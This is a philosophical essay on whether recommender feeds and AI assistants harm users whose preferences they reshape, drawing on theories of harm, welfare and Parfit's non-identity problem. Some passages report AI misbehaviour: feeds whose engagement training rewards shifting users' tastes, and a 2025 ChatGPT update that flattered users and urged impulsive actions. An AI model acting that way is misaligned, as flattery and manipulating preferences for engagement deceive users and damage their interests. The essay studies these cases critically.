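# Can a system harm users whose preferences it shaped?

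## The question and the terms it needs

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as videos or posts, for each user. An assistant is a conversational AI system that answers, advises or acts for a user. Both respond to what people want and can change it in the process. Whether such a change can harm the user is partly a philosophical question about what harm and welfare are, and partly a factual question about whether the systems really have this effect. The difficulty comes mainly from users whom the system has changed and who are now content.

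Suppose a woman rates a life of reading 8 out of 10 and a life of scrolling 3 before she installs a video feed. After some months of use, she spends her time scrolling, and she rates scrolling 8 and reading 3. The no-system baseline is how her preferences and her life would have developed without the system. In this case, she would have kept reading and kept her original ratings. Whether the feed left her worse off depends on which set of ratings we use to compare the two lives.

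| Ratings used | Life with the feed (scrolling) | Life without it (reading) | Effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her old ones | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Her new ones | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Those she holds in each life | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The feed left her 5 points worse off by her old standards and 5 points better off by her new ones. If we rate each life by the standards she would have while living it, both lives score 8 and the comparison shows no harm.

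The last row is appealing because it never judges a life by tastes that the person living it doesn't share. It assumes that an 8 before the change and an 8 after it represent the same amount of welfare, but someone whose tastes have shifted may also use the scale differently. The problem doesn't depend on an exact tie, though, since the last row would still show no harm if the second figure were a 9.

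### The puzzle

Set out in steps, the reasoning behind that last row runs:

1. A system harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. How well off she is depends on how far her life satisfies the preferences she holds in that life.
3. The feed changed her preferences, and her present life satisfies the new ones as fully as a life without the feed would have satisfied the old ones.
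4. So the feed did not harm her.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who dislikes it has to reject a premise or argue that the conclusion matters less than it seems to. Defenders of a non-comparative account of harm, on which an act can harm someone by putting her in a bad state even if she would not otherwise have been better off, reject premise 1. The same reply is made to the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong people who would not have existed without it. Others accept that welfare is preference satisfaction but reject the closing words of premise 2. They would measure the woman's welfare by other preferences, such as her earlier ones or those she would hold if she were fully informed. Critics of adaptive preferences, which people form or alter in response to a restricted set of options, also dispute premise 2, because they doubt that satisfying such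 preferences shows much about how well a life is going. Premise 3 is a factual claim, and experiments, usage records and surveys bear on it. Someone who objects to manipulation can accept the whole argument and still say that the feed wronged the woman without harming her.

Premise 1 comes from the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson (2018) gives the standard formulation, on which an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares how she fares as a result of the event with how she fares in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen. The puzzle depends only on the "only if" part of the account.

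That half has a known weakness, which philosophers call the preemption problem, and it is serious for platforms. If this feed had not existed, a rival might have replaced it and changed her in the same way. She would then score 3 with or without the feed, even by her old standards, so the account would imply that the feed did not harm her, even on the measure that was worst for it. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence against this problem fails and that the account's neutrality between theories of well-being is an illusion. Whether or not that is right in general, premise 1 settles little by itself in the woman's case, because it requires a comparison without specifying what to compare. The zero in the table came from the choice of ratings.

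Changing the point of comparison doesn't help either. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends a temporal version of the comparative view as more plausible than the counterfactual one. The temporal version compares how well off someone is now with how well off she was before. The woman was at 8 before the feed, by the preferences she held then, and she is at 8 now.

### What welfare might be

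Premise 2 assumes one side of an old dispute about what makes a life good for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the usual division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, which have quite different implications for the woman's case.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a user's ratings matter only as signs of how she feels. If an evening of scrolling is as pleasant as one spent with a novel, she has lost nothing, but if it leaves her flat and irritable, she is worse off, even though she gives that life an 8.

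Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Premise 2 belongs to this family, which had trouble with manufactured wants long before anyone built a feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. The drug is free, never runs out, and causes real suffering if the user skips it. If more satisfied desire always makes a life better, there is reason to start taking the drug, which seems absurd. One repair gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, so that a wish not to be an addict outweighs the satisfied daily cravings. This repair helps the woman only if she still wishes to be a reader. A system that changed her view of her whole life along with her evening habits would pass the test.

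On an objective list theory, some things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. If the reading life held more of these goods, the feed made her worse off, and her new 8 doesn't change that. The standard objection is that the theory is elitist, because it counts things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also wants or enjoys them. She is still worse off on the hybrid theory, at least if scrolling brings few of those goods. Without the feed she would have had knowledge and wanted it. She now wants to scroll, but gets much less from it that is worth having. The hybrid seems the most natural way to say that the feed harmed her without simply overruling her, though the list still has to be defended.

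### What counts as a changed preference

A preference here means a ranking of one thing over another that guides a person's choices. Many other things can make someone pick up her phone, so that act alone doesn't show a preference.

She may have learned something. Suppose she has always wanted to speak Portuguese and discovers that the feed carries good lessons. Scrolling rises in her ranking, but only because she now believes it will help her get something she already wanted. If she became convinced that the lessons were bad, scrolling would drop back to 3. Decision theorists call a preference derived if it depends on other wants and beliefs in this way, and fundamental if it doesn't. The puzzle is about fundamental preferences. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, because news sometimes changes what people want by its emotional force. For example, someone might stop liking crime novels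 after a burglary at home, without having learned anything about the novels.

Or she may have picked up a habit. She automatically opens the app at every bus stop, yet she still says she would rather be a reader, and she reads on days when she leaves the phone at home. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, would also count this habit as a preference. They define a preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, and they include habits in their account. This breadth suits their aim of founding a research field on how AI systems change people, but it suits premise 2 badly, because a person's life doesn't obviously go better when she carries out more of her habits.

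Behaviour can also change lastingly while preferences stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform tried to get users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late, and between 1 and 5 a.m. the ranking system gave these clips a small boost for a randomly chosen group of users. Each user got at most one boosted clip, and only about 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase persisted for weeks after the campaign ended.

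Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some users less celebrity material than they would have liked, and showed it too rarely to collect the data that would have corrected the error. The reminders produced that data, the system updated, and users watched more. If so, the users' tastes stayed the same and only the system's estimate of them changed. The randomisation makes it fairly clear that the campaign caused the extra viewing. The claim about tastes is an inference, since the platform's logs record what people watched and not how they would have ranked it. A week of seeing friendly celebrities could itself have increased users' taste for celebrity material.

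That gap affects nearly all the evidence on this subject. Choices alone don't show what someone prefers. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot work out both what an agent prefers and how rational the agent is from behaviour without some normative assumptions. A reader who scrolls every night might love scrolling, or might be bad at doing what she wants. Economists still often treat choices as revealing preferences, and recommender systems do much the same when they infer tastes from clicks. On that view, any lasting change in what the woman chooses is a change in what she prefers, and the habit at the bus stop is no longer a separate category.

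### How a system can change preferences unintentionally

A video platform can lead the woman to give up books without anyone there wanting her to. Most large feeds rank items by predicted engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time or return visits. On the Chinese platform, each candidate video gets a score that combines predictions of how long the user will watch it and whether she will like or share it, weighted according to the company's business goals. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), the consumer recommenders of the mid-2000s were mainly designed to return items related to what a user had searched for or used before. YouTube later switched from counting clicks to counting watch time. There was a good reason for the change, since clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, but the company was also trying to make its advertising profitable at scale at the time.

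The worry about preferences arises when training rewards engagement over a long period. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the platform has more material for them or because people who hold them strongly watch more. A feed has plenty for someone who loves short clips and very little for someone who loves long novels. If a certain run of videos tends to turn novel lovers into clip lovers, later watch time goes up, and training reinforces whatever produced that run. Nothing in the engagement score penalizes the change itself. This is an argument about incentives, and Carroll and colleagues said that the extent of unwanted influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

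A system may influence users even without an incentive to do so. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely, and treats unwanted changes in preferences as one downside of relying on them.

Assistants learn from other signals, but unintended results can arise in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its ChatGPT assistant that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in a small trial liked the model, so the company launched it, then began to withdraw it three days later. The episode is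 evidence of how the model behaved, but OpenAI doesn't report whether the update changed what any users wanted.

### Everyone's preferences come from somewhere

The complaint against the feed can't be simply that it shaped her, because everything shapes people. Franklin and colleagues list physical surroundings, other people, skills and a person's own past behaviour among the influences on preference, and a person free of all these would have no tastes.

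Suppose a teenager rates scrolling 8 and reading 3, and over a school year an English teacher reverses those ratings. The teenager is 5 points worse off by her old ratings and 5 points better off by her new ones. If each life is rated by the person living it, both score 8. These numbers are the same as the feed's, yet hardly anyone thinks the teacher did harm. So if the feed did harm, the reason must be something the ratings leave out.

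One candidate is that reading is better for people, which brings back the objective list. Another is how the change came about. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's preferences are or will be, from preferences about the process that forms them. A pupil who chooses a literature course may well hope that it will change her taste, and she can see the teacher trying to change it. The woman with the feed perhaps wanted to stay a reader and did not know that anything was changing her preferences. But meta-preferences can be influenced too, and if asked today, she may say that she is glad to have changed.

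## The non-identity argument and the replies to it

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem concerns people who, unlike the woman with the feed, can't compare two possible lives of their own. In one of his best-known cases, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. She is too young to be a good mother, so the child gets a bad start, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have conceived from a different egg and had a different child. Her actual child can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, because he would never have existed. Yet many people think she should have waited, and their reason seems to be what her choice does to the child.

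This judgement conflicts with a principle that Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls it the person-affecting intuition and extends the conflict to whole policies. Suppose a community decides to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. But the decision affects who has children with whom, and when, so the people in the poorer future would very probably never have existed if the community had conserved them. As long as those people's lives are worth living, the decision was not bad for any of them.

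Jens Johansson (2018), in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, sets out the reasoning for a woman called Wilma, mostly following the philosopher David Boonin. If Wilma conceives now, her son Will is going to have an incurable disease and a life just barely worth living. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have a healthy and much happier child, Liam. She finds the pills inconvenient and conceives now. The argument that she did nothing wrong goes:

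1. Her action makes no one worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If it makes no one worse off, it harms no one.
3. If it harms no one, it wrongs no one.
4. If it wrongs no one, it is permissible.

The argument about the feed also depends on the idea that harm means leaving someone worse off. Replies to Parfit that reject this idea might therefore help the woman too.

### From creating people to changing them

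Although a feed doesn't bring anyone into existence, the philosopher David Heyd (2009) argues in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem* that the same reasoning covers choices about what sort of person an existing human being becomes. He distinguishes numerical identity, which is being one and the same human being and is settled around conception, from biographical identity, the values, attachments and culture that make someone the sort of person they are. Parents, society and eventually the person herself build this biographical identity over many years.

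Heyd argues that to call a different upbringing better for someone, we need a standard of what is good for her, and she gets that standard partly from the upbringing she had. A different upbringing would have given her a different standard, so she has no neutral point from which to call either life better for her. Heyd uses himself as an example. His parents raised him as a secular Israeli Jew, but they might have raised the same baby to be an English Anglican priest, whose life might have been easier or more successful by some impersonal measure. Heyd thinks it would make no sense for him to complain that they didn't, because the priest would not have been him in the sense that matters for judging what is good for him.

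Heyd also discusses Jewish children whom Christian families hid and raised during the Holocaust. He asks whether a girl whose parents had died should return to a Jewish environment after the war. There is no doubt which child she is, and she is too young to decide for herself. But the usual rule of following the child's best interests supports two answers. Staying Christian would be easier for her, since she barely remembers her origins. But the people who first raised her treated her as Jewish, and if the person whose interests count is that Jewish child, her interests lie in remaining Jewish. If we consider her only as a human being, Heyd thinks that her guardians are in effect creating an identity for her, and that morality doesn't limit which one they create.

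Adults can change themselves in the same way. Heyd asks how Paul could compare his life after his conversion on the road to Damascus with his life before it. His old Jewish values would favour the earlier life, and his new Christian vision would favour the later one. Even if there are objective reasons to prefer the Christian life, Heyd finds it hard to see how they could show that it was better for Paul. He raises the same doubt about a philosophy professor who wonders whether he should have gone into politics, because the professor's career has formed the preferences he now judges by.

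Applied to the feed, Heyd's argument would mean that neither the reader's ratings nor the scroller's can measure whether the change was good for the woman. The effect in the last row of the table would then be left blank instead of recorded as 0.

Some writers think that feeds affect people this deeply. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists the power to reshape users' personal identity among three ways recommender systems may limit autonomy. Carroll and colleagues point out that whoever chooses which recommender to deploy also chooses, at least implicitly, which internal states to induce in users. A platform making that choice is somewhat like the parents in Heyd's examples.

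### Does the argument reach the user of a feed?

Heyd concedes that biographical identity is subjective and a matter of degree, and that outsiders may find his examples overblown. He has in mind traits like culture, religion and moral character, without which a person would find her life meaningless. A preference for short videos over novels rarely matters that much. If the woman is much the same person with somewhat different tastes, she can compare the two lives in the ordinary way, and the argument doesn't apply to her. It is more likely to apply when months of recommended videos lead a user to a new faith or new politics.

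Even then, the change may be gradual, which is a problem for the argument. Suppose a feed takes a year to turn a devout man into an unbeliever. He remains recognisably the same person through any one week, so he can judge that week's change by the values he held when it began. A defender of Heyd could say that the man would welcome the later changes, but the early ones would still be for the worse, and it would be odd if they stopped being so because more followed. The argument also implies that the more thoroughly a system changes someone, the less she can complain about it.

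A bigger difference from Parfit's cases is that the user existed beforehand. The woman already had a settled preference for reading when the feed began to influence her, whereas the girl's child had no interests before conception that could be set back. Heyd's own rule for choices about one's future supports the woman's case. He says that someone thinking of converting or emigrating must go by his present values and not by the good of his "future self". By that rule, if the woman had known what the feed would do, she should have counted it as a loss of 5 points and had reason to refuse. It is hard to see why a company that in effect makes this choice for her may ignore a consideration that she herself ought to follow. This reasoning doesn't apply to the parents of a newborn, because their child has no values yet. The hidden children had already begun to acquire an identity, which is perhaps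 why Heyd finds a strong argument for treating them as Jewish.

Heyd can't reply that the reader is gone and so nobody is left whose wishes the feed could have frustrated. He agrees with the philosopher David DeGrazia that numerical identity comes first, meaning that a biography has to belong to a particular human being. The human being who wanted to keep reading is still here. Whether her old wishes still count towards how well her life is going is a separate question.

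*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) separates these questions in a similar way for AI systems that might have interests. A self can stay continuous with its past while its goals change, and the change need not harm it. But the later self can approve of the change equally whether it was informed or its objection was directly erased. On desire-based theories of welfare, deleting a lasting commitment may frustrate an interest even if the later self is content.

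Heyd also allows criticism based on traits that last through the change. Paul could argue that his Christian life suited his character and dispositions better than the old one had. If the woman has always been curious and quick to tire of repetition, a friend could similarly argue that reading suited her better. The friend would need evidence about her character, but her present ratings alone wouldn't refute the argument.

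Heyd goes further in a footnote replying to Jeff McMahan, who had doubted whether someone injured before birth can complain of the injury if he has adapted and now even prefers his condition. Heyd says the adult's preferences should not decide the matter, because it is enough that this same person could have had better opportunities. So it seems Heyd should call it harm if a feed wore away a user's ability to concentrate, even if she didn't mind. His argument rules out calling changes in what people care about harm, but it doesn't rule this out for damage to their abilities. For most users of a feed, then, it doesn't show that the comparison is meaningless. The original puzzle remains, which is that the result of the comparison depends on the ratings.

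### Harm without a comparison

Elizabeth Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, denies that an action harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Surgery is the most persuasive case for the view she rejects. A doctor cuts open a patient's abdomen to remove a swollen appendix. The wound hurts, but otherwise the patient would have suffered worse pain and soon died. People tend to say that the doctor did no harm, because the patient ended up better off. Harman replies that we clearly know only that the doctor acted permissibly. In her view, the doctor does harm the patient by damaging her body, and this is a reason against operating, but preventing worse pain and death is a stronger reason to operate.

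Harman then considers a society that could relax its rules on radioactive waste. This would spare people now some inconvenience but later cause deformed babies, burned children and early deaths from cancer. It would also change who is born. Harman says that causing a person pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms that person, even if they would not otherwise have existed. She offers this as a sufficient condition for harm, not a full definition.

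An opponent can object that the relaxed rules also give these people everything good in their lives, which outweighs the illness. Harman agrees that these benefits count in favour of relaxing the rules. But if society keeps the strict rules, other people will exist and enjoy roughly the same benefits, so the benefits don't favour either option. The remaining difference is that relaxing the rules causes serious illness while keeping them causes some inconvenience, so relaxing them is wrong.

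The point about parallel benefits also applies well to software. Suppose a feed leaves some users sleepless and anxious, and the company replies that these users enjoy it enough to be better off overall. If the company could have offered a feed that they would enjoy about as much and that let them sleep, their enjoyment doesn't justify the harm.

For Harman, it also doesn't matter whether the users are glad to have the feed. She imagines a man whom the Nazis imprisoned in a concentration camp. His suffering there so deepened his character and his understanding of life that his life went better overall, and he doesn't wish it had never happened. The Nazis still harmed him and acted wrongly, and they would have acted wrongly even if they had foreseen and intended the benefit. This example shows fairly conclusively that a victim's later approval doesn't rule out harm. Harman returned to the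 subject of being glad afterwards in a 2009 paper.

It doesn't show that the woman with the feed is a victim, though. The prisoner went through something terrible, while the woman has spent her evenings doing what she likes. Harman suggests identifying harms by comparing a person's state with a healthy bodily state. In a footnote she adds a healthy mental state, so that the emotional trauma of a child with a very young mother also counts. A user who can't sleep or can't stop falls below this baseline, but one who sleeps well, sees her friends and prefers clips to novels doesn't. We could say that a healthy mind enjoys long books, but that would be an objective list theory expressed in medical terms.

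Other non-comparative accounts give similar results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Eduardo Rivera-López, on which bringing a child into existence harms the child if its quality of life falls below some normal threshold. Bonnie Steinbock speaks of wronging a child rather than harming it, and requires a decent minimum that includes the ability to feel pleasure, learn and have relationships. The woman easily meets both standards.

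Harman's account may also miss what is wrong in Parfit's own cases. Ben Bradley has remarked, and Johansson agrees, that Wilma's choice still seems wrong if the disease causes Will nothing bad in itself and only limits how much he can enjoy life, so that he gets small pleasures where Liam would have had large ones. Since Will suffers no pain or injury, the natural explanation of why Wilma should have waited is that she had a better alternative. If scrolling is a lesser pleasure than reading, the satisfied user is more like this version of Will than like Harman's cancer patients. But this explanation again relies on a comparison, and we would first have to show that the reading life was better.

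On Harman's account, too many things also seem to count as harms. Molly Gardner describes a surgeon who operates on a blind man and gives him dim vision, the most surgery can do. Dim vision is worse than healthy sight and the surgeon caused it, so the operation is a harm by Harman's baseline. By the same reasoning, an assistant that made a desperately lonely man only slightly lonely would have harmed him. Harman could reply, as she does about the appendix, that stronger reasons justify the harm. That reply is less convincing here because an incomplete improvement need not involve a wound or any other drawback to justify.

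Seana Shiffrin's account, from a 1999 paper on wrongful life, comes closer to what bothers people about feeds. She imagines that someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. The gold more than compensates you for the injury, but the blow still harmed you. Shiffrin distinguishes harms such as broken limbs, disabilities, pain and significant losses from pure benefits such as pleasure, goal fulfilment and nonessential knowledge. According to Harman, she suggests that the harms all, roughly, interfere with a person's ability to control her life through her will.

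People can lose control of their lives without being in pain, so this account can cover harms that Harman's clear cases leave out. It clearly applies to someone who opens the app at every bus stop while wishing she were reading. It is much less clear whether it applies to the satisfied user, who wants to scroll and does, so that her will and her life match. We could say that the feed interfered earlier, by changing what she wanted, but then we need to say which influences on the will count as interference, or the English teacher did harm too. Which influences count is mostly a question about manipulation and autonomy. Shiffrin's lists don't settle whether the satisfied user is harmed either. Losing a love of reading looks like a significant loss by her old standards, but missing out on what novels teach may only be a lack of nonessential knowledge.

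### A compound victim

Wilma's action makes neither Will nor Liam worse off. Johansson considers whether it makes something he names William worse off, which has both of them as parts. This requires Timothy Williamson's view that merely possible people exist as non-concrete things. On that view, William has a concrete part, Will, and a non-concrete part, Liam. William shares Will's brain, so he also shares Will's experiences and low well-being. If Wilma had waited, Liam would have been the concrete part, and William would have been as happy as Liam. Her action therefore makes William worse off, so it can count as harming him on the comparative account.

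Johansson doesn't believe in merely possible people, and claims only that the proposal deserves attention. One strange consequence of it is that if William exists, so does a compound of all of Wilma's possible children, and she has harmed that compound too. Another is that we would harm a compound of some moderately happy person and a happy possible child by not having the child.

One objection, which resembles Heyd's argument, is that Will's and Liam's bodies, minds and life stories would differ so much that perhaps William can't count Liam's happier life as one he missed. Johansson answers that many people would say we can harm an ordinary person by depriving him of a much better life, even a radically different one. Like many others, Johansson prefers his own life to a much happier one in which he would be a very different person, but he suggests this may show only that it can be rational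 to prefer an action that harms us. If he is right, Heyd's professor could be worse off for having chosen philosophy and still reasonably not regret it.

The woman's case doesn't need a compound, since one ordinary human being would have lived either life. Even if we treated the reader and the scroller as two people, as a strict reading of Heyd might suggest, and combined them, the compound would be as well off with the feed as without it, because both lives score 8. In Wilma's case, the compound provides the missing victim, and that victim is worse off because Liam would have been much happier than Will. The woman's case already has a possible victim, but a compound doesn't provide the agreed loss it lacks.

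### Badness without a victim

Many philosophers respond to Parfit by dropping the requirement that a bad choice be bad for someone. The simplest version of this response is the total view, on which the girl should have waited because the world would then have contained more well-being. This accounts for the cases of the girl and the depleted resources, but it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Judging by average well-being avoids that conclusion, but it rules out adding a very happy child to an even happier population.

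Feeds don't raise these problems, at least directly, because they change people without changing how many there are. The total view still gives no reason to object to the change in the woman, because she contributes 8 to the total whether she is a reader or a scroller. If a feed gave a million people tastes that were easier to satisfy, raising each from 8 to 9, the total view combined with a preference theory of welfare would imply that the world had improved. This is close to the usual defence of recommender systems. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, report that a dominant view in the literature justifies these systems by how well they satisfy preferences, and they dispute that view.

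An impersonal criticism of the feed has to appeal to something besides satisfied preferences. Larry Temkin, for example, thinks how good an outcome is depends partly on ideals such as fairness and human flourishing. Heyd tests this idea with a case in which we shape our descendants, by education or genetics, so that they don't care about justice. If this would be wrong even though they never missed justice, then justice seems to have value apart from what it does for anyone. Heyd resists that conclusion because he thinks values have to be values for someone and the world has no interests of its own.

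The impersonal view is fairly plausible when a change affects a whole society. If feeds made everyone indifferent to fairness, many people would think something had gone wrong even if everyone were content. It is much harder to believe that the world got worse because one woman gave up novels. Even where the view is right, it doesn't follow that the feed harmed her.

### Accepting that nothing wrong was done

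The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. Heyd and Boonin both do so for Parfit's cases, though Heyd would say that such choices fall outside the part of morality that protects the person created. Imagine one couple who can only ever have a seriously ill child, and another who could have a healthy one by waiting a year but don't bother. The two children suffer equally, but we sympathise with the first couple and condemn the second. Heyd concludes that our disapproval is a judgment of the parents' characters and not of what they did to their children.

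One could judge a platform in the same way. A company that doesn't care what becomes of its users, so long as they keep watching, deserves criticism even if a particular user has nothing to complain about. This may well be part of what people object to, but it seems incomplete. We want the company to care because what it does can make users' lives better or worse.

Boonin tries to explain the intuition away by arguing that people with low well-being have usually been made worse off by something, so we assume the same about the unusual cases where nothing could have made them better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers who keep the distinction in mind still think depleting the resources is wrong. But a similar explanation is somewhat plausible for the feed. People who imagine someone scrolling all evening may picture her as tired and regretful, and keep that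 picture after hearing that she is neither.

It is also easier to accept that nothing wrong was done here than in Parfit's cases, because no one is ill or poor. That conclusion may be right for a change in taste from novels to clips, but it is harder to accept for deeper changes. If an assistant had gradually turned a man against his family, and he was now content without them, this view implies that neither he nor anyone acting for him would have a complaint on his behalf.

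### Objections that do not depend on identity

The comparative account has other problems even when everyone involved already exists. The most pressing for platforms is pre-emption, as in the case of the rival feed that would have changed the woman anyway.

One repair is to allow that several events can together harm a person even if none of them does so alone. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, begin with two people who each fire a fatal shot at a man at the same moment. Neither shot made him worse off than he would have been without it, since the other would have killed him. But he would have been better off if neither person had fired, so the two shots together harmed him. Two feeds could likewise together harm a woman who uses both at once, if either would have been enough to make her give up reading.

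Carlson and colleagues argue that the best-known versions of this repair fail. In their counterexample, a man with a terrible headache takes two pills. Either alone would have cured him, but together they also give him heartburn. Each pill left him worse off, because without it he would have had the cure and no heartburn. Neil Feit's theory treats a collection of harmful events as harmful, so it counts the two pills together as a harm. But if he had taken neither pill, he would still have had the headache, so by the matching account of benefit they also benefited him. The same pair of events can't be both harmful and beneficial overall. The repair also fits poorly with a rival feed that the woman never used, because the theory covers events that together harmed her, and the rival has so far done nothing to her.

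*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) deals with pre-emption by asking what caused the bad outcome. In its example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and if he hadn't, a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack caused his death, which left him below a default level of well-being, so it harmed him on the causal account, though not on the comparative one. Likewise, the feed caused the woman to stop reading even if a rival would have done the same, so its owner can't excuse itself by pointing to the competition.

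This seems the right way to treat the rival feed, but the result depends on which default is chosen. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which adapts the comparative account for AI systems, also recommends measuring harm against a specific default action or policy instead of assuming that the agent does nothing. For a feed, the default might be no feed, a chronological list of posts, or whatever the industry normally offers. Aaron Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, similarly restricts the comparison to relevant alternatives. If the question is how a platform should rank its videos, the relevant alternatives are presumably the other ways it could rank them, not a rival's product.

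Fixing the default doesn't settle the original puzzle, even if the default is the woman's life as a reader. The repairs stop a company from escaping blame on the grounds that a competitor would have done the same. That matters a good deal in practice, but the repairs work only after we have decided how to measure her welfare.

A newer objection to the comparative account applies to ordinary cases of harm as well as unusual ones. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises Adam Wingårdh's argument that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without it nor true that he would not have been. The woman's case may be an example. Without the feed she might have read every evening, taken up another app, or met someone at a book club and moved abroad, and perhaps nothing settles which. If Wingårdh is right,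 most ordinary injuries do not count as harm under the comparative account, so the fact that her case does not count either is little evidence that the feed was harmless.

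## Which preferences measure a changed user's welfare

Suppose we know that without the feed, the woman would have gone on reading and kept her old ratings. We would still have to decide whether her old preferences, her new ones, both or neither measure how well her life is going.

Derek Parfit's addictive drug example, discussed earlier, tests whether creating a desire in someone and then satisfying it does them any good. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, uses it against what he calls summative theories, which add up all your desires by strength, counting fulfilled ones as pluses and unfulfilled ones as minuses. You mildly dislike being an addict and having to carry supplies around, which counts as a small minus. Satisfying your strong craving each morning adds a large plus every day. On a summative theory, someone who made you an addict would therefore have done you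 a favour.

We could ignore any desire that a person would rather not have. Parfit rejects this repair because someone in great pain would rather not have the desire for it to stop, and the theory would then imply that the pain isn't bad for him. He prefers to count only global preferences, which are a person's preferences about her life, or some part of it, as a whole. You took the morning cravings into account when you formed these preferences, so the theory doesn't count them again.

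This gives the right answer about the drug because you would prefer not to be an addict, both before and after you became addicted. The woman's ratings are already global, since they compare whole ways of living, but unlike your preference about addiction, they reverse.

Parfit has another case that is closer to hers. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would not regret either choice. If we judge only by the preferences he has in the life he actually leads, each evening is better than the other, which is a contradiction. So he also counts the preferences he would have had in the alternative, and goes by the stronger one. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed at home, staying at home is better for him. By this rule, a contented user can still be worse off. If the feed had left the woman rating scrolling 6 and reading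 5, her new preference would be much weaker than the old one, and the reading life would have been better for her. With her actual ratings, both preferences have a strength of 5 points, so neither life is better.

*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) calls this kind of tie the problem of prudential neutrality. A desire theory seems to imply that you should be neutral between satisfying a desire you have and replacing it with an equally strong one. The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes this implication look worse with an imagined pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, goals and loved ones but raise her lifetime satisfaction. The essay suggests that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather honour her present attachments. Many people would refuse such a pill, and they don't seem mistaken about their own interests.

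### Better off, as judged by themselves

We could ask the user instead of constructing a measure. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthier dishes first. A nudge passes if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, we imagine asking the person after the nudge, when she has had time to reflect, has all the relevant evidence and makes no errors of reasoning.

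The test works well when the person's aims stay fixed. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three kinds of case. In the first, people know what they want, and the nudge helps them find it. In the second, they have trouble with self-control, and the nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, they would be content with whatever the nudge led to, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's remark that people in the third case will be "happy and possibly grateful", even if they didn't want the nudge beforehand. They think they are better off, so in that sense the nudge passes the test.

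The philosopher L. A. Paul studies experiences that change what a person values, such as becoming a parent. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test is indeterminate for these experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. The woman's case has the same structure. She is glad she has the feed, but she would also have been glad if a friend had talked her out of installing it. Paul and Sunstein think that a direct appeal to welfare might settle such cases, but they see serious questions about whether the two lives are commensurable (measurable on one scale).

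Giving the user more information may not settle which preferences measure her welfare. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that what a fully informed person wants still depends on her character, so two well-informed versions of one person can disagree. A reader and a scroller may both know everything about novels and clips and still like different things. We could define ideal preferences as those that track what is really worth wanting, but then her welfare depends on what is worth wanting rather than on her preferences, and we are back to an objective list.

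Requiring a user's approval both before and after the change would rule out the feed, since the woman would have said no beforehand, but it would also rule out the English teacher, whose pupil began by preferring to scroll. A system can also pass this test and still be bad for someone. Pettigrew describes a man who slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying child-free, and rates the two lives 128 and 120. Parenthood would sour him on everything, so that he would then rate them 12 and 8. He would endorse parenthood both before and after, yet it seems better for him to stay child-free with a slight regret. A user could likewise approve of a feed at both times if he expected to rate life with it 9 and life without it 8, and it then left him so jaded that he rated them 3 and 2.

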